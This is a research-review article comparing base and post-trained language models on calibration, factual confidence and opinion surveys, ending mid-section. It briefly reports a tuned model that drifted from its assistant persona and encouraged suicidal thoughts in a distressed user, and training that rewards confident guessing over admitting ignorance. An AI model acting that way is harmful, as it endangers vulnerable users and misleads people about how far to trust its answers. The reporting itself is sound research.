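A base model can imitate many different speakers and, according to *On the functional self of LLMs*, has no reason to identify with any of them. A prompt makes some of these speakers more likely than others. One example is Pythia 12B, an open base model from before chatbot text became widespread. In an informal follow-up to the 2024 refusal experiment, it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the parties "User" and "Assistant". It refused every request when the prompt opened by describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though many of these refusals were confused claims of being unable to help.

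Even with a fixed prompt, a base model can simulate different speakers. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant*, an informal experiment, had the DeepSeek V3.1 base model continue an opening line that announced a conversation between a human and a named AI assistant. It collected 50 continuations for each of three assistants that didn't exist when the model's training data ended. The model usually began by inventing details about the assistant. One simulated GPT-5 said that, as an AI language model, it had no feelings, which is a stock phrase of real chatbots. Another, in a conversation set in Boston in 2017, said it was conscious. The author picked these conversations out of many, some of them incoherent, so they show the range of speakers but not how common each is.

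The effect of the speaker can be written as a sum over possible speakers *s*:

$$p(\text{yes}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s p(s\mid\text{prompt})\,p(\text{yes}\mid s,\text{prompt})$$

In this made-up case, a base model answers the question about compulsory voting on two different web pages:

| Speaker | Chance of saying yes | Share of speakers, school website | Share of speakers, comment thread |
|---|---|---|---|
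| Civics teacher | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Libertarian blogger | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Anyone else | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall chance of yes | | 68% | 41% |

The result falls from 68% to 41% although no speaker has changed their mind. A survey that used only the school website would report majority support.

Defenders of base models can accept this and reply that the spread over speakers is what they want to measure, and that the base model's "view" of compulsory voting is the whole table rather than one opinion behind the answers. Similarly, Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona, in their case an AI assistant.

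The reply works well for comparisons that keep the prompt fixed. Tice and colleagues asked their four models the same questions in the same eight formats, so the gap between 45% and 9% must come from the training text. The 45% figure is much less informative on its own, because a different description of the assistant could have changed it. A researcher can likewise specify the speaker and compare the answers a model gives as a civics teacher with those it gives as a blogger.

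The shares in the last two columns are harder to defend as facts about the model, because there is no neutral prompt for asking the question. Averaging over many prompts helps, but the result still depends on which prompts the researcher collected, much as a poll depends on whose phone numbers were on the list.

A model can also produce a plausible average without simulating distinct speakers. Haller and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the answer a model gave the higher probability matched the politician's actual answer. Across the seven questions, the Llama 70B base model was right 54.5% of the time, less than the 61.6% it would have scored by always giving the majority's answer. The tuned version was right 83.9% of the time. Some of the base model's errors probably come from a general bias towards yes, which tips near-even predictions the wrong way. Even so, the tuned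 model simulated individuals much better in this test, which counts against preferring base models on the grounds that they contain many voices.

Tuned models don't always speak as one character either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A tuned model has a default character, which makes it clearer whose views it expresses when it answers a question without other context, but that character can change with the context.

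### Checkpoints between base and chat model

When a developer has saved versions from between the base model and the finished chat model, researchers can question those as well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two models after each of three post-training stages: training on long reasoning, instruction tuning without reasoning, and DPO. Researchers could use the same design to find the stage at which an opinion on compulsory voting appears.

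A model that has had only supervised tuning will usually answer plain questions and hasn't yet learned from preference pairs, but it still reflects its developer's values. Tice and colleagues used the Olmo 3 instruction data for their supervised stage, and about 150,000 of its 2.15 million conversations are safety examples, which show the model what to refuse and how to talk about it. For an opinion survey, a researcher would do better to tune a documented base model on instruction data without safety or political content, though the model will still learn an assistant's tone.

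Laboratories also describe "helpful-only" versions of their models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Developers train these versions to carry out requests but leave out, or undo, the training to refuse harmful ones. They use them mainly to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. In a value survey, comparing the helpful-only version with the released model could also show which refusals conceal a leaning, for example when the released model declines to take sides on abortion and the helpful-only version answers.

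Training for helpfulness still rewards some responses over others, so the helpful-only model's answer should not be treated as its original opinion. Under the persona selection model, this training also selects a character, perhaps one eager to please the user. Developers rarely release helpful-only models, so outside researchers have to rely on whatever results the system cards include.

### Which base models researchers can get

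The argument for questioning a base model is useful only to researchers who can run one, and developers of the leading commercial models generally keep the base versions to themselves. Haller and colleagues tested only the tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because no hosted service they could use offered the base version. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports only one score each for several models, because they have no base version to compare with.

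Open weights don't fully solve the problem. TrueBase needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, even at one byte each, so most university departments can't run it. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* is more manageable, with 26 billion parameters. This checkpoint comes from before the learning rate started to fall, but it had already trained on large amounts of maths and code. Most matched comparisons therefore use open models of modest size. For now, only the companies that built the systems most people talk to can check whether the results hold for those systems.

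## Factual belief and confidence in the two kinds of model

Questions of fact have right answers, so researchers can check how post-training changes a model's factual beliefs more directly than they can for opinions. They can measure how often the model is right and whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Post-trained models are usually somewhat more accurate than their base models, but their probabilities are a much worse guide to when they are right. Asking a tuned model to state its confidence in words sometimes restores part of the link between confidence and accuracy.

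### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

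$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and *B<sub>m</sub>* the set of answers in bin *m*. Take ten invented answers in two bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 4 | 45% | 1 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 50% or more | 6 | 85% | 3 | 50% | 0.35 |

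The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.29, so the model's confidence is off by 29 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence isn't useful. If this model had given all ten answers with 40% confidence, its ECE would be zero because it got four right, but nobody could use its confidence to spot the mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins.

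Many studies therefore report other measures too. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If every answer in the table has its bin's average confidence, the AUROC is 0.625. If every answer had 40% confidence, it would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

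### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early record of post-training worsening a model's calibration. Few developers have since published a comparison of calibration before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3.

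*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six matched pairs of open base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. It measured confidence as the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each tuned model was tested twice, once with the same plain text as its base model and once with its chat template, which separates the effect of the training from that of the format.

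With plain-text prompts, the tuned models were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base models (71.8% compared with 68.1%). Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was about three times as high, at 0.193 compared with 0.062. Using the chat template raised the tuned models' accuracy by another 1.1 percentage points and their ECE by another 0.027.

The effect varied greatly between models. Without the template, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, while the smallest Gemma model's rose from 0.062 to 0.384. In every family, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one.

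Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but they report a Brier score of 0.42 for the small Gemma model with the chat template. A model with its accuracy could score at most about 0.35 by that method. The numbers fit a calculation that used only the option the model chose. If so, the model gave nearly every answer it chose a probability close to 100%, although only 58% of those answers were right.

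Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model an answer and asked about it directly in three ways. They asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, or asked the model to choose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

| Source of the confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
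|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

The base models were better calibrated on average by every method. The rows are harder to compare with one another because the last three required the models to rate all four options, including ones they would never have chosen.

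The chat format also affected confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. The wording of the prompts also changed slightly, which may explain some of the difference.

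### Why post-training could raise confidence

Next-token training penalises a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but that answer comes next in the text only 60% of the time. Counting everything else as one alternative, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If it lowered the probability to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining is likely to make such easy improvements. But to make this one, the model needs some estimate of how likely it is to end up giving each answer before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one of the argument's three steps in full and weaker versions of the other two.

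To test the theory, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. As the theory predicts, base models that reasoned step by step were not, because a model can't easily foresee an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

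Reinforcement learning can make a calibrated model overconfident. On some set of questions, a model might give one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, with each answer correct at that same rate. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, answering this way earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always giving the more likely answer earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the more likely answer. Once the model gives that answer with 100% probability, it is still right only 60% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from zero to 0.40 even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

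Preference training can have the same effect, because it makes preferred responses more probable even when the alternatives might be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite findings by other researchers that fit this account. Optimising for human preferences can concentrate a model's probability on one answer, and reward models tend to give confident responses higher scores even when those responses are wrong.

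Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues, point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

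These explanations are plausible, but the comparison of six pairs doesn't test them, because it includes no checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. Supervised tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so it might do less harm than the later stages.

### Confidence stated in words

If reinforcement learning mainly distorts the probabilities of answers, a tuned model might still be able to report how uncertain it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five tuned models. Because token probabilities were unavailable for many of the models, they sampled ten answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's own probability. They also asked each model for a guess and the probability that it was right, or for four guesses with a probability for each, in which case they scored the one with the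 highest probability.

The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, share of samples | TriviaQA, one guess | TriviaQA, four guesses | SciQ, share of samples | SciQ, one guess | SciQ, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
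| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking the models for four guesses helped most on the science questions. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the models remained badly calibrated. GPT-4's ECE there was 0.445 when confidence was estimated from samples and still 0.198 when the model gave four guesses.

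A lower ECE didn't always mean a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Claude 1 and Llama was worse than the share of samples at identifying the questions they had answered correctly. Tian and colleagues tested only tuned models this way, so their results show that stated confidence can be the better measure for a tuned model, but they don't show that it restores the base model's calibration.

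Their results don't necessarily conflict with the high errors for stated percentages in the comparison of six pairs, because the two tests asked for different things. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of four options, only one of which is right, and its first choice is right 75% of the time. Its ECE is 0.15 if only its first choices are scored, but 0.65 if all four options are. The score for the first choice is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know how far to trust the model's answer. The score for all four matters more for belief, because a model that rates four incompatible answers at 90% each doesn't have a coherent degree of belief in any of them.

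Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that the wording of a question affects a tuned model's uncertainty more than a base model's. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models and used the variation in meaning among the answers to predict whether the model was right. With a single wording of each TriviaQA question, the AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 and barely changed the base model's. A second set of questions gave the same pattern. Rewording the question is therefore an easy way to get better estimates of uncertainty from a tuned model, though in this test it closed only about half the gap with the base model.

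### Do reasoning models recover calibration?

Two recent studies of reasoning models seem to disagree. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence in models at three stages: an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a model tuned on long chains of reasoning, and a version of that second model with further reinforcement learning. These are their results for the 32-billion-parameter models on AIME, a difficult maths competition, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

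| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 |
| Tuned on reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 |
| With reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 |

Much of the first improvement on AIME comes from higher accuracy. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% after tuning on reasoning. Confidence therefore changed little, while accuracy rose enough that most answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the same sum is about 70%, so confidence fell, and the higher AUROC shows that it also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

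On the factual questions, tuning on reasoning made calibration worse. Reinforcement learning reversed this in the 32-billion-parameter models but only slightly in the 14-billion-parameter ones. The reasoning models also admitted ignorance far less often. Over SimpleQA and another factual test, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model declined to answer 2,492 times, compared with 76 and 63 times for the reasoning models, which were hardly more accurate. Zeng and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from the expected calibration error (ECE), so it doesn't reflect this drop in admissions of ignorance.

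Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, in its mode without long reasoning. They call the starting model "Base", but it had already been post-trained. During training, the probability the model gave to its own solutions, which was their main measure, rose on average from about 0.88 to 0.98. A score that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

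Yet over the five maths tests, the ordinary ECE from the same probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The overconfidence score is also hard to interpret. Under its published formula, it omits some of the ECE's terms, so it could never exceed the ECE.

The studies therefore differ in what they measured (stated confidence or token probabilities), in the score they emphasised, and in how the models were trained. When Ma and colleagues measured stated confidence, its ECE also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372. But its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, while Zeng and colleagues found that AUROC on maths rose. The results still conflict on whether reinforcement learning helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the different starting models and training may explain this.

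This kind of training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Ma and colleagues also tried a separate reward for stated confidence, based on how close it was to the model's actual success rate. The model's ECE fell to 0.128, and its accuracy was about the same as under ordinary GRPO.

### Reading a sentence's probability or asking about it

Calibration concerns how sure a model is of an answer. A researcher can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to two statements, without asking it for an answer. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) did this for the base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters, using about 2,000 pairs of sentences, one plausible and one implausible. A model passed a pair if it gave the plausible sentence the higher total probability. The table shows the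 percentage of pairs passed.

| Example pair | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 95 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 93 / 93 | 100 |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 91 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 | 99 |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 82 / 73 | 79 / 74 | 71 / 71 | 95 |

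Instruction tuning made little difference except on the hardest sentence pairs, where Mistral's score fell by nine points and Falcon's by five. Much of the drop came from active-voice sentences. Using pairs with nearly the same words reduces the influence of word frequency and length, but it doesn't correct for the many obvious truths that people leave unwritten.

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models which sentence was more plausible, using four kinds of prompt. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of them, even in their tuned versions. On the nanny pairs, the tuned Mistral model was right 84% of the time when it had to choose between numbered sentences, compared with 73% when its sentence probabilities were used. When it was given a definition of plausibility and had to judge each sentence by itself with a yes or no, it scored at chance (50%), so a researcher who had tried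 only that prompt would have concluded that the model did not know who usually tutors whom.

A second experiment showed that sentence probabilities also have a weakness. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if the text has only called her a cute child. Every model gave the decisive word, such as "beak", a higher probability after the explanatory context in at least 90% of cases, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a model gives "yellow tail" a higher probability, whether or not the earlier text explained the beak. The probability of the decisive word is therefore the better measure when the statement depends on context.

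These were small models from 2023. In the larger comparison by Bondielli and colleagues, written answers overtook sentence probabilities as models grew. Kauf and colleagues' result is still a reason for caution when questioning small models or base models.

### Which belief each measure captures

Sentence probabilities measure belief only in the limited sense of showing which statement the model assigns a higher probability as text. The probability of an option's letter, or the share of sampled answers that choose that option, is closer to an answer with a level of confidence. In a base model, however, this confidence is still a prediction of how a document continues. It matches the chance of being right when similar documents usually give correct answers, as quiz pages do, but not when most of them repeat a myth.

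A base model's probabilities are better evidence than a tuned model's of how strongly the training text supported one short answer over another, provided the model can answer without working anything out. A tuned model can assign nearly 100% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. A prompt that fixes the answer format helps, but it should contain no hints, because base models repeat a false claim stated without support more readily than tuned models do.

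For questions that take several steps, the tuned model's written answer is usually better evidence of what it can work out. Training can improve or distort the model's stated confidence independently of that answer. Smolin and Wilder's most capable models made decisions that fitted the probabilities they stated, which gives some support for treating those probabilities as beliefs in the more demanding sense. But stated confidence changes when an answer is moved from the user's turn to the assistant's, which counts against treating it as a belief, because a degree of belief shouldn't depend on who gave the answer. None of these measures reads the model's internal states, which would require something like Du and colleagues' truth probe.

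Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40% as the capital of Australia, and its tuned version gives "Canberra" 99%. The tuned model may have learned something about Australia, or the training may only have sharpened an existing preference. Since either could explain the change in probability, distinguishing them requires comparing the accuracy of the two models' first choices on many similar questions. Sharpening leaves the first choices unchanged, while new knowledge should correct some of the wrong ones.

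## Values and opinions in the two kinds of model

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's, check whether the answers are consistent across related questions, and track how they change during training. They usually find that tuned models' opinions differ from those of their base models and vary less. The size of the measured difference, and which model performs better, depend heavily on the task and the scoring method.

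### OpinionQA and the first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now very old, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter. They compared each model's distribution over the options with that of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

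Their score starts from the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how many steps along the scale each would have to go. With *N* options, the score for a set of questions *Q* is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\text{WD}(q)}{N-1}\right)$$

Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

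The table gives the scores of two models from each company, one base and one trained on human feedback.

| Group | OpenAI davinci, base | OpenAI text-davinci-003, tuned | AI21 j1-grande, base | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
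| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

In this research, text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, though people often cite the research as evidence that human feedback moves models to the left. The model moved away from conservatives more than from liberals, and the closest ideological group changed from moderates to liberals. The closest income group changed from the poorest to the richest. AI21's tuned model hardly differed from its base model, so training on human feedback doesn't always have a large effect.

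The general loss of similarity occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Suppose liberals split 70–30 on a yes-or-no question. A model that gives their majority answer 99% of the time scores 0.71 for similarity to liberals, while a model that splits 50–50 on everything scores 0.80. A model with no preference can therefore score higher than one that strongly favours the group's majority answer.

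Santurkar and colleagues compared the models with an exaggerated version of each group's opinions, in which the most common answer has nearly all the probability. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were close to the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates. They describe the result as a caricature of those groups.

The base models' closeness to moderate and low-income Americans may be an artefact too, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that those groups' answers were nearest to an even split. The comparison also doesn't use clean matched pairs. The companies had published so little about their models that Santurkar and colleagues couldn't rule out instruction tuning in j1-grande, one of the supposed base models.

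The models didn't consistently match the same group across topics. Text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on some topics, such as religion. When people were grouped by traits such as income or ideology, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on only 57.5% of topics, averaged across these traits. For davinci, the average was 56.2%.

### Speaking as a respondent or predicting the public

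Grief-Albert and colleagues compared emulation, where a model answers as a respondent, with estimation, where it predicts the public's answers. They tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. The tuned 32B model came from the slightly later Olmo 3.1 release.

The study used 59 Pew questions about economic matters, each with four options. For emulation, it collected 100 free-text answers per question from each model, and a language model matched the answers to the options. It did this for the public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. For estimation, the tuned models had to give a percentage for every option, while the base models completed a partly written list of percentages.

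The main measure of error was total variation distance (TVD). For a question with human distribution *H* and model distribution *M* over the options,

$$\text{TVD}(H,M)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i)-M(i)|$$

It is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. In this invented example, four options measure support for compulsory voting:

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
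|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Base model | 20% | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| Tuned model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |

The base model's differences are 10, 5, 5 and 0 points, which add up to 20. TVD is half the sum, so the base model's is 0.10. The tuned model's differences are 25, 60, 20 and 15 points, which add up to 120, so its TVD is 0.60. TVD ignores the order of the options, whereas the Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. The Wasserstein distance is 0.15 for the base model and 0.75 for the tuned one.

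These are the real average errors, with the base model's figure first in each cell:

| Model pair | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.457 / 0.703 | 0.236 / 0.213 | 0.492 / 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.415 / 0.573 | 0.278 / 0.285 | 0.605 / 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.443 / 0.643 | 0.223 / 0.185 | 0.460 / 0.347 |

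Base models were better at emulation in every pair and for every group. Tuned models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs, and the two models in the smallest pair were about even. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model tested only on estimation, had the lowest errors, at 0.142 and 0.267.

The base models did best at emulation, but their average TVD was barely better than the 0.271 that would result from giving every option 25%, and the largest base model did slightly worse than that. The base models beat this even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TVD, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, so their misplaced answers tended to be close to the right option.

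The tuned models evidently contained better information about public opinion than their answers as simulated respondents suggested. Qwen's error was 0.458 when it answered as a respondent and 0.213 when it estimated the percentages. For anyone who needs only the percentages, the best method tested was to ask a tuned model with at least 14 billion parameters to estimate them. Someone who needs realistic individual answers has more reason to use a base model, because the tuned models' answers were much more repetitive. The proportion of two-word phrases shared by a pair of answers was 8 to 14 times as high for tuned models as for base models.

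The prompts may have widened the gap in emulation. When no group was specified, Grief-Albert and colleagues instructed the tuned models to "reflect the full range of American opinion". A model can't do that in a single answer, and it has no access to its other 99 answers. The base models got an interview transcript without this instruction. The researchers also separately tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scoring the first token instead of free text. The base models again did better at every size, but at 14 billion parameters the result was close to an even split.

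### Differences between groups

A model can match the public overall and still get the differences between groups wrong. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the TVD between every pair of the six groups, both in the survey and in each model's emulated answers. The differences were about 70% of their survey size in the base models and about twice their survey size in the tuned models. If two groups differ by 0.20 in the survey, a typical base model would show a difference of about 0.14 and a typical tuned model about 0.42.

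The tuned models' exaggeration suggests stereotyping, but it could also come from concentrating each group's answers on one option. If one group splits 60–40 on a question and another splits 40–60, the TVD is 0.20, but a model that gives each group's majority answer 90% of the time would show a difference of 0.80. For groups that split 80–20 and 60–40, the TVD is also 0.20, but the same model would show no difference because both groups have the same majority answer. The average ratio therefore can't show how much of the exaggeration comes from stereotypes.

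The base models also matched the survey better on which groups were further apart. The rank correlation between the survey's differences and the model's was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned ones, though it was almost identical for the largest base and tuned models (0.607 and 0.593). These correlations are imprecise because there are only 15 pairs of groups, and the pairs overlap.

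*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety on a broader set of values. Instruction-tuned models expressed a narrower spread of values than base models. Tuning also shifted the centre of that spread, in a direction that varied between models, so it did more than make the base models' answers less varied.

### Are base models more consistent?

A model with a real opinion should give compatible answers to related questions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with about 8,000 questions, written mostly by GPT-4, on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases of the same question, and across different questions on the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They also compared multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones, and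 answers in different languages.

The base models were more consistent than the tuned ones, especially within topics. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 is the maximum for two options, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model averaged 0.12 and its tuned version 0.19. The tuned model's inconsistency also varied far more between topics. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. The results for paraphrases are less clear because the paper's text and one of its captions conflict about whether Llama 3 follows the general pattern.

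The measure itself may favour base models. It builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *P′* with their average *M*:

$$\text{JS}(P,P')=\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P'\,\|\,M)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms so that the result runs from 0 to 1. Take two invented models that both favour yes on one euthanasia question and no on the other:

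| Invented model | Yes to the first question | Yes to the second question | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly undecided | 55% | 45% | 0.007 |
| Decided | 99% | 1% | 0.92 |

The first model looks almost perfectly consistent because its answers show almost no preference. If base models spread their answers more evenly, as other surveys found, they would get low inconsistency scores on every topic, which is roughly what Moore and colleagues observed. Tuned models take definite positions, so any change of position raises their scores a lot.

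The comparison with people has the same problem. The 84 participants who answered several questions on one topic had an average inconsistency of 0.29, higher than either Llama model's. But a person's answer counted as 100% for one option, while a model could divide its probability between options.

### Neutral answers

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found no general advantage for base models. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models about each post in five ways, such as whether the model agreed with it or supported it. The model could answer "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers recorded only the chosen label, so a model that was close to 50–50 was scored the same as one with a strong preference.

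The table shows how closely each model's answers to the five prompts agreed, first with all answers included and then with "neutral" and "not sure" left out. The last two columns give the share of neutral answers.

| Model pair | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned | Without neutral, base | Without neutral, tuned | Neutral, base | Neutral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 0% | 11.4% |
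| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Tuning made Llama more consistent, Gemma much less so, and Qwen slightly less so. Excluding neutral and unsure answers, no tuned model was less consistent than its base model. The tuned Gemma therefore seems to have switched mostly between taking a side and giving a neutral or unsure answer, and seldom switched between support and opposition.

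Osman and colleagues suggest that the additional neutral answers reflect developers' efforts to make models politically neutral. The number of neutral answers also depends on the answer options in the survey. In OpinionQA, the tuned models rarely chose the refusal option, in some cases only 1–2% of the time, although developers were already encouraging them not to take sides.

### Why consistency doesn't show a value

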